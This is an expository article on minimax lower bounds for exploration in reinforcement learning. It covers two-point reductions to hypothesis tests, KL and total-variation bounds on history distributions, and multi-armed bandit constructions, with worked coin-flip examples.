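# Lower bounds on exploration in reinforcement learning: how nearly identical environments are built and why an agent cannot tell them apart

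## What a lower bound on exploration claims, and how it becomes a test between two environments

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by trial. An agent takes an action, receives a reward, finds itself in a new situation and adjusts what it does next. It isn't given a description of its environment, so it has to use some of its actions to find out what they yield, which is called exploration. A lower bound on exploration is a theorem stating that no algorithm can succeed in every environment of a given kind with less than a certain amount of exploration. Most proofs construct two or more environments that are almost identical but call for different behaviour, then show that an agent with too little data cannot tell which one it is in.

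### The agent and its history

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of S states, a set of A actions and, for each state-action (a pair of a state and an action taken in it), a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses the episodic version, where the agent acts for H steps and then starts afresh. In the discounted version, the interaction never ends, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. In both versions, the agent knows the states and actions but not all of the probabilities.

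A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For someone who knows the whole MDP, a policy that uses only the current state (and, in episodes, the step) can be optimal. A learner's choices should also depend on what it has found out, so Domingues and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a history-dependent policy. It maps every possible history, meaning the full sequence of states, actions and rewards so far, to a probability distribution over the next action. If the algorithm must also stop and recommend a policy, they add that policy and a stopping rule, which may also use only the history.

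This definition deliberately includes policies that use careful counting, neural networks, private randomness or unlimited computing time. A lower bound that holds for all history-dependent policies therefore comes from limits on the agent's information, so faster hardware does not lower it.

### Two ways of keeping score

The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns. Given a tolerated loss ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, the sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of interactions it needs before it can return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Some papers instead use the term for the number of episodes in which the agent's current policy is more than ε worse than the best, a definition under which the agent never has to stop or return a policy.

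Regret is the total reward an agent loses over all its interactions, compared with always following the best policy. An agent that takes the best action in 700 of 1,000 rounds and an action worth 0.05 less in the other 300 has a regret of 15.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) converts a regret bound into a sample complexity bound by running a low-regret algorithm for K episodes and returning one of the K policies it used, picked at random. The average loss of that policy is the regret divided by K, and by Markov's inequality its actual loss exceeds 1/δ times that average with probability at most δ. So an algorithm with small regret also yields a good policy, and a lower bound on sample complexity implies one on regret. But if regret grows like √K, the number of episodes this conversion needs grows like 1/δ², whereas a direct analysis usually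 needs only a factor of log(1/δ).

### For every algorithm, a bad environment

An upper bound concerns one algorithm and all environments: somebody exhibits a method and proves that it copes everywhere in the class. A lower bound reverses the order. Whatever algorithm one picks, some environment in the class makes it pay. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, write the quantity that both kinds of theorem close in on as

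min over algorithms of (max over environments of the cost),

and they trace this minimax criterion to the statistician Abraham Wald. Upper bounds press on it from above, lower bounds from below.

The prover must be able to choose the environment after inspecting the algorithm, because no single environment is hard for every algorithm. For any environment, there is an algorithm that ignores all data and plays that environment's best policy from the first step, so its regret there is zero. Such an algorithm can do badly only in a different environment, so the proof needs at least two.

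Researchers can use a lower bound to decide when to stop looking for a better algorithm. In bandits, which are environments with a single state and several actions ("arms"), known algorithms have regret of order √T over T rounds. Chi (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether one should search for an algorithm with regret of order T^(1/3) or T^(1/4), or prove that none exists. No such algorithm exists. For K arms, Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, gives a lower bound of order √(KT) and a guarantee of order √(KT log T) for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, so only a factor of √(log T) remains open to improvement.

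### From a good algorithm to a test

The simplest way to prove a lower bound is statistician Lucien Le Cam's two-point method from 1973. It reduces a learning problem to deciding which of two possibilities is true.

In a small example, the environment has one state and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.55. The risky action flips a coin and gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the reference environment the coin is fair, so the safe action is better by 0.05 on average. In the alternative environment the probability of heads is 0.6, so the risky action is better by 0.05 on average. A policy that takes the risky action with probability q loses an average of 0.05q per round in the reference and 0.05(1 − q) in the alternative. These losses add up to 0.05 for every q, so no policy is within 0.02 of the best in both environments. The two environments form a hard pair if they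 are also difficult to tell apart.

The reduction then goes as follows, with ε = 0.02 in the example.

1. Suppose some algorithm is good in both environments: in each, it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Build a test from it. Run the algorithm in the unknown environment, take the policy it returns, and work out on paper whether that policy is within ε of the best in the reference. If it is, declare "reference"; if not, declare "alternative". The tester can do this because both environments are fully specified, and only the identity of the one that produced the data is in doubt.
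3. If the data came from the reference, the test errs only when the algorithm failed, which has probability at most δ.
4. If the data came from the alternative, the test errs only when the returned policy is good in the reference. Such a policy is not good in the alternative, so again the algorithm failed, and again the probability is at most δ.
5. The two error probabilities of this test therefore sum to at most 2δ. If every test that sees the same amount of data has errors summing to more than 2δ, the algorithm cannot exist.

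The argument does not depend on how the algorithm works. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) uses the same argument for estimation. If two candidate values are 2s apart, an estimator that is within s of the true value can be used to test which candidate is true, by choosing the one nearer to the estimate.

For regret, the test uses the number of times the agent took the risky action instead of the agent's recommendation. After T rounds, the test returns "alternative" if the agent took the risky action in more than half of them. If the test is wrong in either environment, the agent took the worse action at least T/2 times, and each time added 0.05 to its regret. The expected regrets in the two environments therefore sum to at least 0.025T times the sum of the two error probabilities.

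### How alike two histories are

What remains is to bound the errors of all tests at once. Write P for the distribution of the history in the reference and Q for its distribution in the alternative. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

TV(P, Q) is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. A test is an event E, the set of histories it classifies as "reference". Its two error probabilities sum to 1 − P(E) + Q(E), which is at least 1 − TV(P, Q). *Information tools for analyzing tests* (Garivier, 2023) illustrates why by generating the two histories jointly so that they are identical with probability 1 − TV(P, Q). When they are identical, the test gives the same answer in both environments, so it is wrong in one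 of them. An algorithm can therefore be good in both environments only if TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − 2δ.

Total variation is the right quantity for errors, but it is hard to calculate for repeated flips. The distance between one flip of the fair coin and one of the 0.6 coin is 0.1, while the distance for n flips has no simple formula. The obvious estimate adds 0.1 for each flip. At δ = 0.05, this proves only that at least 9 flips are necessary, which is far below the number actually needed.

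Proofs therefore measure the data with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with natural logarithms. For independent observations it adds up exactly, so n flips have n times the divergence of one (for an interactive history a similar sum holds, with expected numbers of visits in place of n). It has two quirks. It is infinite if something possible under P is impossible under Q, since a single sighting then settles the matter. And it is not symmetric: fair against 0.6 gives 0.0204, while 0.6 against fair gives 0.0201. The order matters in proofs because the average runs over the first distribution, which for most constructions means counting visits in the reference environment.

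Two inequalities lead back from KL to total variation. Pinsker's inequality is the better known:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

Pinsker's inequality is tight for small divergences, and Canonne (2022) shows in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* that its constant cannot be improved. But total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality is uninformative once KL passes 2, where its upper bound on total variation exceeds 1. Combining it with TV ≥ 1 − 2δ gives KL ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)². This requirement never rises above 2, however small δ becomes, so Pinsker's inequality can show that an agent needs some evidence, but not that the amount needed grows without limit as δ shrinks.

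The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality repairs this. In the form most useful for tests, for any event E,

P(not E) + Q(E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P‖Q)).

Rogers gives the proof line by line. On each history, the test's error includes either P or Q, so the sum of the errors is at least the sum over all histories of the smaller of the two. The sum of the larger of the two is at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the smaller-value sum and the larger-value sum is at least (Σ√(PQ))², which is at least exp(−KL(P‖Q)) by Jensen's inequality. Dividing by 2 shows that the sum of the errors is at least ½ exp(−KL(P‖Q)).

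Now an algorithm with failure probability δ in both environments needs 2δ ≥ ½ exp(−KL), that is,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ log(1/(4δ)).

This grows without limit as δ shrinks, and it is the source of the factor log(1/δ) in lower bounds. Canonne recommends a slightly stronger version, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is never worse than Pinsker's inequality by more than a factor of √2. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises the ½ to e^(−1/e), about 0.69, and credits the inequality to papers by Bretagnolle and Huber from 1978 and 1979.

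### A fair coin against a coin of bias 0.6

The divergence per flip of a fair coin from one with heads probability ½ + b is ½ log(1/(1 − 4b²)). In the example, b = 0.1, so the divergence is ½ log(1/0.96), or about 0.0204. If the test may err with probability at most 0.05 whichever coin is flipped, the number of flips n must satisfy 0.0204n ≥ log(1/0.2) = 1.609. This gives n ≥ 78.9, so at least 79 flips are necessary. The safe action gives the same reward in both environments, so taking it does not help tell them apart. An agent that takes the risky action a fixed number of times must therefore take it at least 79 times before it can return a policy within 0.02 of the best with 95% reliability.

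At this error level, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound that is better by one flip. The difference between the two methods becomes clear when the test must be more reliable. The last column of the table uses a third method, which Garivier also derives. Processing data cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence of the whole history is at least the divergence between the test's yes-or-no answers, which is (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ).

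| Allowed error δ | Flips needed, by Pinsker | Flips needed, by Bretagnolle–Huber | Flips needed, by comparing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 79 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 158 | 221 |
| 0.001 | 98 | 271 | 338 |
| 0.000001 | 98 | 609 | 677 |

Pinsker's column stops at 98. In the Bretagnolle–Huber column every further factor of ten in reliability costs about 113 more flips.

The lower bound of 79 flips is too low by a factor of three or four for a tester who fixes n in advance, but it depends correctly on both the bias and δ, which is what theorists usually want from such a bound. If the tester compares the share of heads with 0.55 after n flips, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of error to at most exp(−0.005n), so 600 flips are certainly enough. A normal approximation puts the actual requirement near 270. Part of the gap comes from fixing n in advance rather than from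 looseness in the bound. Garivier shows that a tester who can stop once there is enough evidence needs, on average, only a quarter of the flips required by the fixed-n guarantee when the two coins are nearly fair and δ is small, which matches the lower bound. Learning agents can often stop early too, so the smaller figure is the relevant one for them.

### What a construction has to supply

Every lower bound of this type needs three things from its environments, and the coin example has all of them in miniature.

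The two environments need a value gap, meaning that no policy is good enough in both. Otherwise the agent could do well without learning which environment it is in. In the example, the safe payment of 0.55 creates the gap because it lies halfway between the average payments of the two coins.

The distance per visit has to be small, but making the environments more alike also reduces the reward lost by a mistake, which is the gap. With a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.1 (and the safe payment moved to 0.505), the gap shrinks tenfold, the divergence per flip falls a hundredfold to 0.0002, and the lower bound rises from 79 flips to 8,046. The factor 1/ε² in so many bounds comes from this tradeoff. In an environment with many states, a small difference in one transition probability may decide the rewards of many later steps, so the gap can be large even though the distance is small.

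The last step is to count the places the agent must check. Suppose there are 200 coins instead of one. All are fair in the reference environment, and each coin has its own alternative environment in which only that coin is biased. Flipping one coin gives no information about the others, so the agent needs about 79 flips of each, or about 15,800 in all. Some problems require a test among all the alternatives at once. The agent uses the results of earlier flips to choose which coin to flip next, so the amount of information it collects is not fixed in advance, and a proof has to account for its choices over the whole history.

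## The induction over history length: how the distance between two histories grows

The formula for n independent flips does not apply directly to an agent's history, because the agent's next action depends on what it has already seen. The lemma that replaces it shows that the distance between two histories grows only when the agent visits an informative state-action, meaning one where the two environments differ. Each visit adds at most the distance between the two outcome distributions there.

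### The agent's choices cancel

Suppose the fair coin is the reference and the coin with heads probability 0.6 is the alternative. An adaptive agent flips once, flips again only if the first flip was heads, and then stops. Three histories are possible. "Tails" has probability 0.5 in the reference and 0.4 in the alternative, "heads, heads" has 0.25 and 0.36, and "heads, tails" has 0.25 and 0.24.

Domingues and colleagues write such probabilities as a product. For a history s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, … the probability is

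μ(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here μ is the distribution of the first state, π is the agent's policy and p gives the transition probabilities. (If rewards are random, p covers the reward as well as the next state.) The agent has only the history to go on, so after the same history it chooses each action with the same probability in both environments. When one divides the probability under the reference, P, by the probability under the alternative, Q, every π cancels:

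P(history) / Q(history) = product over steps of p(s′ | s, a) / p′(s′ | s, a).

The factors at state-actions where the environments agree are equal to 1, so only the visits to informative state-actions remain.

Private randomness cancels too. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give the agent a fresh uniform random number in each round, and this number has the same distribution in both environments. Balsubramani (2026) points out in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* that the argument doesn't require independent observations or a fixed plan for collecting them. The agent must be the same in both environments, though. If it had a hint about its environment from outside the history, it would follow a different policy in each, and the π factors would not cancel.

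### Adding up total variation

Let Pₙ and Qₙ be the distributions of the first n items of the history, and let z be the next item, which is either an action or an outcome. For every history h of length n,

|Pₙ(h)P(z|h) − Qₙ(h)Q(z|h)| ≤ Pₙ(h) |P(z|h) − Q(z|h)| + |Pₙ(h) − Qₙ(h)| Q(z|h).

This is the triangle inequality, with Pₙ(h)Q(z|h) as the point in between. Summing over all z and h and halving gives the induction step:

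TV(Pₙ₊₁, Qₙ₊₁) ≤ TV(Pₙ, Qₙ) + expected TV of the next item,

where the expectation runs over histories from the reference. The distance starts at 0 because both environments draw the first state in the same way. If the next item is an action, it adds nothing. If it is an outcome at the state-action (s, a), it adds d(s, a), the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions there. After any number of steps,

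TV(P, Q) ≤ sum over (s, a) of E_P[N(s, a)] × d(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of visits and E_P is the average in the reference.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) use the induction in this form, as a chain rule for total variation, in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) uses an older, cruder bound from a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford. That bound multiplies the largest difference per step by the episode length H, which treats every step as informative. If only one step in 50 is informative, counting only the informative steps makes the bound 50 times smaller.

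In the two-flip example, the agent flips 1.5 times on average in the reference environment, so the bound is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The actual distance, computed from the three histories, is 0.11.

### Adding up KL divergence

Taking the logarithm of P/Q turns the product into a sum with one term per visit. KL divergence is the average of that sum when the history comes from the reference. Whenever the agent visits (s, a), the outcome has distribution p(· | s, a), so the average of log(p/p′) on that visit is exactly the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions. Grouping the visits by state-action gives

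KL(P‖Q) = sum over (s, a) of E_P[N(s, a)] × KL(p(·|s, a) ‖ p′(·|s, a)).

This is Lemma 5 of Domingues and colleagues, who count visits separately for each step of the episode because their transition probabilities may change from step to step. Unlike the total-variation sum, it is an equality, and the two-flip agent confirms it. Directly from the three histories, the divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.36) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.24) = 0.0306,

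and from the lemma it is 1.5 × 0.0204 = 0.0306.

Only visits under the reference count, because KL divergence averages over its first argument. The divergence in the other direction uses the average number of flips in the alternative, which is 1.6, and equals 1.6 × 0.0201 = 0.0322. Both equalities are true, but the first is usually far more useful. If an agent makes 10,000 flips in the reference among the 200 coins of the earlier example, at least one coin gets 50 flips or fewer on average. In the alternative where that coin is the biased one, a good agent may flip it thousands of times, but these flips don't enter the sum. The prover can therefore use the budget in the reference to find a rarely flipped coin, without knowing anything about how the agent behaves once that coin is good.

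The same formula holds when the environments differ in their rewards. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) uses it with normally distributed rewards of variance σ², where a visit contributes (r − r′)²/(2σ²) for mean rewards r and r′. In many constructions, most steps in the history add nothing to the sum. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) compares environments with identical transitions whose rewards differ only at the end of a long chain of correct actions. That reward is a fair coin flip in one environment and a flip with heads probability ¾ in the other, so each arrival at the end contributes about 0.144 and the earlier steps contribute nothing. In the tree-shaped environments of Domingues and colleagues, the sum has a single term.

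### An agent that decides when to stop

An agent that must return a policy usually stops once it has collected enough data, so the length of its history is random. The equality still holds if the stopping rule is a stopping time, meaning that the agent decides whether to stop after each episode using only the history up to that point.

If the agent can choose when to stop, the probability of the history gains a factor for stopping, but this factor depends only on the agent and cancels like the others. The number of terms in the sum is harder to handle because it now depends on the terms themselves. For example, an agent could stop just after a run of heads, which might bias the average log-ratio. If we subtract from each log-ratio its expected value given the past, the running total of the differences is a martingale. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, under certain conditions, the expected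 total is still zero when the agent stops. The expected sum of log-ratios therefore equals the expected sum of divergences per visit, as it does at a fixed time.

For the optional stopping step, Balsubramani assumes that the expected stopping time is finite. *BanditSpec* (2025), which applies bandit algorithms to speculative decoding (a way of speeding up text generation), makes the same assumption and also checks that the divergence per pull is bounded. Domingues and colleagues assume only that the agent stops with probability 1 and that the log-ratios are bounded, which is not enough. For example, a gambler who bets one unit at a time on a fair coin and leaves when one unit ahead will eventually leave with probability 1, so the expected profit is one unit even though each bet is fair.

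The lemma is still correct. The theorem applies if the agent must stop after at most n episodes. As n grows, the expected visits and the divergence both increase to their values for the original agent, which may be infinite. If the expected stopping time is infinite, any lower bound on it holds trivially.

The earlier lower bounds for telling the fair coin from the 0.6 coin (79 or 130 flips at δ = 0.05, depending on the method) now also apply to agents that choose freely when to flip and when to stop. For these agents, they bound the average number of flips in the reference environment.

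### From the history to one number

The guarantee of an algorithm concerns something much smaller than the whole history, such as whether the returned policy is good or how often the agent took an action. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz connect the two with what they call the fundamental inequality. Let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that one can calculate from the history. Then

sum over (s, a) of E_P[N(s, a)] × KL per visit ≥ kl(E_P[Z], E_Q[Z]),

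where kl(x, y) is the divergence of a coin with heads probability x from one with heads probability y. They prove it for bandits, and Domingues and colleagues combine the same two ingredients for MDPs.

By the lemma, the left side equals the divergence between the histories. For the right side, we flip a coin that lands heads with probability Z. The flip depends only on the history, so it adds no divergence, and its overall probability of heads is E_P[Z] in the reference and E_Q[Z] in the alternative. Processing data cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between these two coin distributions is at most the divergence between the histories. If Z is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, this is the comparison of yes-or-no answers.

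Allowing Z to take fractional values makes regret easier to bound. Suppose that in 100 rounds an agent takes the risky action 10 times on average when the coin is fair, and let Z be the share of rounds in which it does so. The left side of the inequality is 10 × 0.0204 = 0.204, so kl(0.1, E_Q[Z]) is at most 0.204 and E_Q[Z] is below 0.382. When the coin has bias 0.1 in the agent's favour, the agent therefore takes the safe action in at least 61.8 rounds on average and loses 0.05 each time, so its regret is at least about 3.1. Garivier and colleagues contrast this with earlier proofs, which had to choose particular events and bound their probabilities one at a time.

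Balsubramani gives the exact amount of information lost in going from the history to Z, which is the average divergence that remains between histories with the same value of Z. For coins, keeping the number of flips and the number of heads of each coin loses nothing. Keeping only the share of rounds spent on one coin loses more, but that share is what a regret guarantee constrains.

### Why KL usually wins

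Suppose the coins have heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.55, and the agent flips 100 times. Summing the total variation over the flips gives a bound of 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. The KL divergence is 0.005025 per flip and 0.5025 in total, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by about 0.50. The true distance is about 0.38.

The two bounds grow at different rates. For a small bias b and n visits, the total-variation sum is bn, while KL is close to 2b²n, which becomes about b√n after Pinsker's square root. The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which every flip pushes the two histories apart in the same direction. In real data the flips partly offset one another, and the square root reflects this. With b = 0.05, the total-variation bound reaches 1 after 20 flips and Pinsker's after 398. In general, the bounds reach 1 after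 about 1/b and 1/b² flips, so a proof that uses the total-variation sum yields a lower bound proportional to 1/ε when the correct rate is 1/ε².

Balsubramani gets a slightly tighter bound than either by keeping the sum of √(PQ) over histories, which the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces with a function of KL. This lowers the bound for the 100 flips to 0.47. For a fixed number of flips of nearly equal coins, keeping the sum improves the exponent in the Bretagnolle–Huber bound by a factor close to two. The gain is smaller for adaptive agents, because they stop sampling an arm once they have enough evidence against it. On a bandit built from movie ratings, the factor for standard algorithms had fallen to between 1.03 and 1.40 after 3,000 rounds.

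### The chance of ever getting there

Both sums count every visit. If an informative place is hard to find but easy to return to, this is wasteful, and a third bound does better. Let R be the event that the agent visits at least one informative state-action. For a history outside R all the factors agree, so its probability is exactly the same in both environments. It follows that P(R) = Q(R), and for any event E,

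P(E) − Q(E) = P(E and R) − Q(E and R) ≤ P(R).

Hence the distance TV(P, Q) is at most P(R), the probability of ever reaching an informative state-action. This bound does not depend on the number of later visits or on how much the two environments differ there.

A lock with 20 binary digits is an example. In the reference environment no code works, and in each alternative one code opens the lock and yields a reward of 1. An agent with 10,000 attempts can try at most 10,000 of the 1,048,576 codes, so there is at least one code that it tries with probability below 0.01. The histories in the reference and in that code's alternative are then within 0.01 of each other, even though the agent could distinguish the two environments by trying that code once.

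Krishnamurthy and colleagues apply the idea to a more complicated lock. They compare the reward in each episode with a reward that is always 0. The total variation distance between the two is the probability of seeing a 1. They bound this probability by induction over episodes. If all earlier rewards were 0, the first non-zero reward can come only from the current episode, and an agent that has seen only zeros has learned little about the code.

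The table compares the three bounds. In the second row, a reward never appears in the reference environment and appears with probability 0.001 per attempt in the alternative. In the third, the agent finds the informative place with probability 0.01 and visits it 500 times if it does, so the expected number of visits is 5.

| Situation | Total-variation sum | KL with Pinsker | Probability of reaching | True distance |
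|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flips, heads probability 0.5 or 0.55 | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 100 attempts at a reward of probability 0 or 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.095 |
| The 0.5 and 0.55 coins again, found with probability 0.01, then flipped 500 times | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

KL works best when the agent can visit the informative places at will and each visit gives weak evidence, as in bandits. The total-variation sum is best for rare but conclusive events, and for places with less than one expected visit. The probability of reaching the informative places is best when the main difficulty is getting to them.

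A proof can also combine these methods by cutting the history off just before the agent first reaches a highly informative state, using KL divergence to measure the weak evidence up to that point, and adding the probability that the agent reaches that state. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates the KL divergence of a history cut off in this way, so the sum has no term for the informative state.

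### The likelihood-ratio argument in older proofs

Before the KL equality became standard, proofs worked with the ratio P/Q. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) still uses this ratio. The paper proves a lower bound of order SAH³/ε² × log(1/δ) for episodes of length H with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample from any state-action pair on request. It takes its environments from Azar and colleagues (2013) and part of its proof structure from a 2004 bandit paper by Mannor and Tsitsiklis.

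For any event E, the probability of E in the alternative is the sum of Q/P over the histories in E, with each history weighted by its probability in the reference. So if Q/P is never tiny on E and E is likely in the reference, E cannot be very unlikely in the alternative.

1. Assume that the algorithm samples the informative state-action too rarely on average. By Markov's inequality, it uses at most ten times the assumed number of samples with probability at least 0.9.
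2. By a Chernoff bound, the number of successes among those samples is probably not far below its mean.
3. When both of these hold, Q/P is at least 2δ.
4. In the reference, the algorithm gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Together with the first two steps, this has probability at least ½.
5. In the alternative, the algorithm therefore gives the same answer with probability at least 2δ × ½ = δ. The answer is wrong there, which contradicts the guarantee.

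Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues get the ½ in the fourth step by multiplying three probabilities as if the events were independent. Without independence, the guaranteed probability is 0.4, which changes only a constant in the result. The second step also needs care because the algorithm chooses its own sample size, so a fully rigorous version needs a bound that holds simultaneously for all sizes up to the limit.

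The KL equality avoids both problems and gives better constants, with the same dependence on H, ε and δ. In their construction, the probability of staying in a rewarding state is 1 − 1/H in the reference and larger by 40ε/H² in the alternative. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, their formula requires about 176,000 samples of each informative state-action. The divergence per sample is 2.03 × 10⁻⁷, so the KL equality with Bretagnolle–Huber requires log(25)/(2.03 × 10⁻⁷), or about 15.9 million samples.

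### Outcomes that are impossible in one environment

The KL equality requires every outcome that can occur in the reference environment to be possible in the alternative as well. If this condition fails at a state-action pair the agent might visit, the divergence is infinite and the method gives no lower bound.

The condition applies in only one direction. For the reward that appears with probability 0 or 0.001, the divergence per attempt is log(1/0.999), about 0.001, when the environment without the reward is the reference. If the roles are swapped, the divergence is infinite. Yet the true distance between the histories after 100 attempts is 0.095 either way. The infinite value is a property of KL divergence and does not mean that the agent can tell the environments apart quickly.

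The simplest way to avoid this problem is to exchange the environments. A prover can also design them so that no outcome has probability 0 in one and positive probability in the other, which is one reason so many constructions use coins near ½. Total variation, the probability of reaching and the squared Hellinger distance need no such condition. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over outcomes, and it never exceeds 2. *B²OMD* (2026) bounds this distance between two histories by a constant times the expected sum of the distances at each step, again with visits counted in only one of the environments. The constant is necessary, so this version is not exact, unlike the KL equality.

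The lemma also relies on the Markov property, because it assigns a fixed divergence to each state-action pair. If the environment draws a hidden reward rule at the start of each episode, the distribution of the next reward also depends on earlier rewards. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) therefore counts how often the agent completes each whole sequence of states and actions.

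## One better arm among many: the bandit construction

In a bandit with K arms, the agent can pull any arm at any step, so exploration requires only pulling arms. The bandit construction shows why a lower bound includes a factor for the number of places an agent must check, and how to choose the size of the difference between two environments.

### The K + 1 environments

In the reference environment, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. In the alternative for arm k, that arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and the rest stay at ½. Arm k is therefore the only informative state-action, and each pull of it adds ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²)), or about 2ε², to the divergence.

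The arms are hardest to tell apart when the starting probability is ½. Raising a coin's probability from p to p + ε gives a divergence of about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) per flip, which is smallest at p = ½. The problem becomes easier when p is close to 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, consider bandits whose best arm always gives a reward. An agent can then try each arm roughly (1/ε) log(K/δ) times and pick one that has never failed, so a lower bound proportional to 1/ε² cannot hold for these bandits.

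Suppose the agent must eventually stop and, with probability at least 1 − δ, name an arm whose mean is less than ε below the best. Every arm qualifies in the reference environment, but only arm k qualifies in the alternative for arm k. The numbers below use K = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

### Why one pair is not enough

A proof that compares the reference only with the alternative for arm 1 can bound only the pulls of arm 1. At best, it gives the same lower bound as for a single coin, about 130 flips in this example, however many arms there are. A better calculation could not raise this bound by a factor of K, because an agent that knows that only arm 1 can be special has no reason to pull the others.

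Comparing two alternatives with each other doesn't help either, because the alternatives for arms 1 and 2 differ at both arms, so a good agent's many pulls of the better arm all add to the divergence. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses this comparison for K = 2, where it weakens the bound by only a constant factor. For larger K, the textbook returns to a reference in which all arms are equal.

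We compare the reference environment with each alternative in turn. Let N_k be the number of pulls of arm k, and let E₀ be the average in the reference environment. Each comparison gives a lower bound on E₀[N_k] for a different k. These averages are all for the same agent in the same environment, so they add up to the average total number of pulls.

### Summing the required visits

The agent may name any arm in the reference environment. It could, for example, name arm 3 whenever it finds no evidence of a better arm. It would then be right in the alternative for arm 3 without ever pulling that arm. The proof has to allow for only one such arm.

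Let p_k be the probability that the agent names arm k in the reference. These probabilities add up to at most 1. In the alternative for arm k, the agent must name arm k with probability at least 1 − δ. Comparing the yes-or-no answers to "did the agent name arm k?" gives

E₀[N_k] × ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²)) ≥ (1 − p_k) log(1/δ) − log 2.

If p_k is close to 1, the right side is negative and the inequality requires no pulls. But the p_k cannot all be close to 1. Domingues and colleagues sum the same inequality over the alternatives in their tree-shaped environments. For the bandit, the sum is

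E₀[total pulls] ≥ ((K − 1) log(1/δ) − K log 2) / (½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²))).

For small δ this is close to (K − 1) log(1/δ)/(2ε²), which has the order (K/ε²) log(1/δ). In the example, the agent needs at least 982 pulls. The convexity of the divergence between two coins gives a slightly stronger bound, because it makes equal p_k the agent's best choice. The numerator then becomes K × kl(1/K, 1 − δ), and the minimum rises to 1,165 pulls.

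One simple strategy is to pull every arm n times and name the one with the most successes. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit its chance of failure to 9 exp(−0.005n), which is below 0.05 once n reaches 1,039, or 10,390 pulls in all. In general, this strategy needs order (K/ε²) log(K/δ) pulls. The median elimination algorithm of Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002) needs only order (K/ε²) log(1/δ), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

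### The version of Mannor and Tsitsiklis

Mannor and Tsitsiklis deal with the free arm by adding an arm 0 that gives a reward with probability ½ + ε/2 in every environment, including the reference. They require the agent to choose an arm within ε/2 of the best. The only right answer is then arm 0 in the reference and arm k in the alternative for arm k. The agent must choose arm 0 with probability at least 1 − δ in the reference and at most δ in each alternative, so it must pull every other arm the full number of times.

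Their proof uses the older likelihood-ratio argument, which gives, for each of these arms,

E₀[N_k] > log(1/(4δ)) / (100ε²),

provided that ε is below 1/8 and δ is below about 0.0046. With nine such arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound comes to about 50 pulls in total. The KL equality applied to the same environments requires 3,040. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) replaces the likelihood-ratio step with the KL comparison and gets log(1/(2.4δ)) divided by the divergence itself, for every δ up to 0.15.

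The 2004 paper's contribution was the dependence on δ. Even-Dar and colleagues already had a lower bound with the factor K/ε², but only for δ above 1/K. With 1,000 arms, their bound does not cover an agent that must be right 99.99% of the time.

### What happens without the reference

The bound depends on the reference being possible. If the agent knows in advance that exactly one arm yields a reward with probability ½ + ε and the rest with probability ½, only the K alternatives remain. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the expected number of pulls then falls to order (K + log(1/δ))/ε². For K = 100 and δ = 0.000001, ignoring constants, that is 114/ε² instead of 1,382/ε².

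Their algorithm first runs a quick search that finds a good arm at least half the time. It then tests only that arm at the full confidence level, and starts again if the arm fails. High confidence therefore requires extra pulls of one arm instead of all K. Without the promise, the agent cannot use this method, because no arm in the reference environment passes the test and the agent has to rule out every arm separately.

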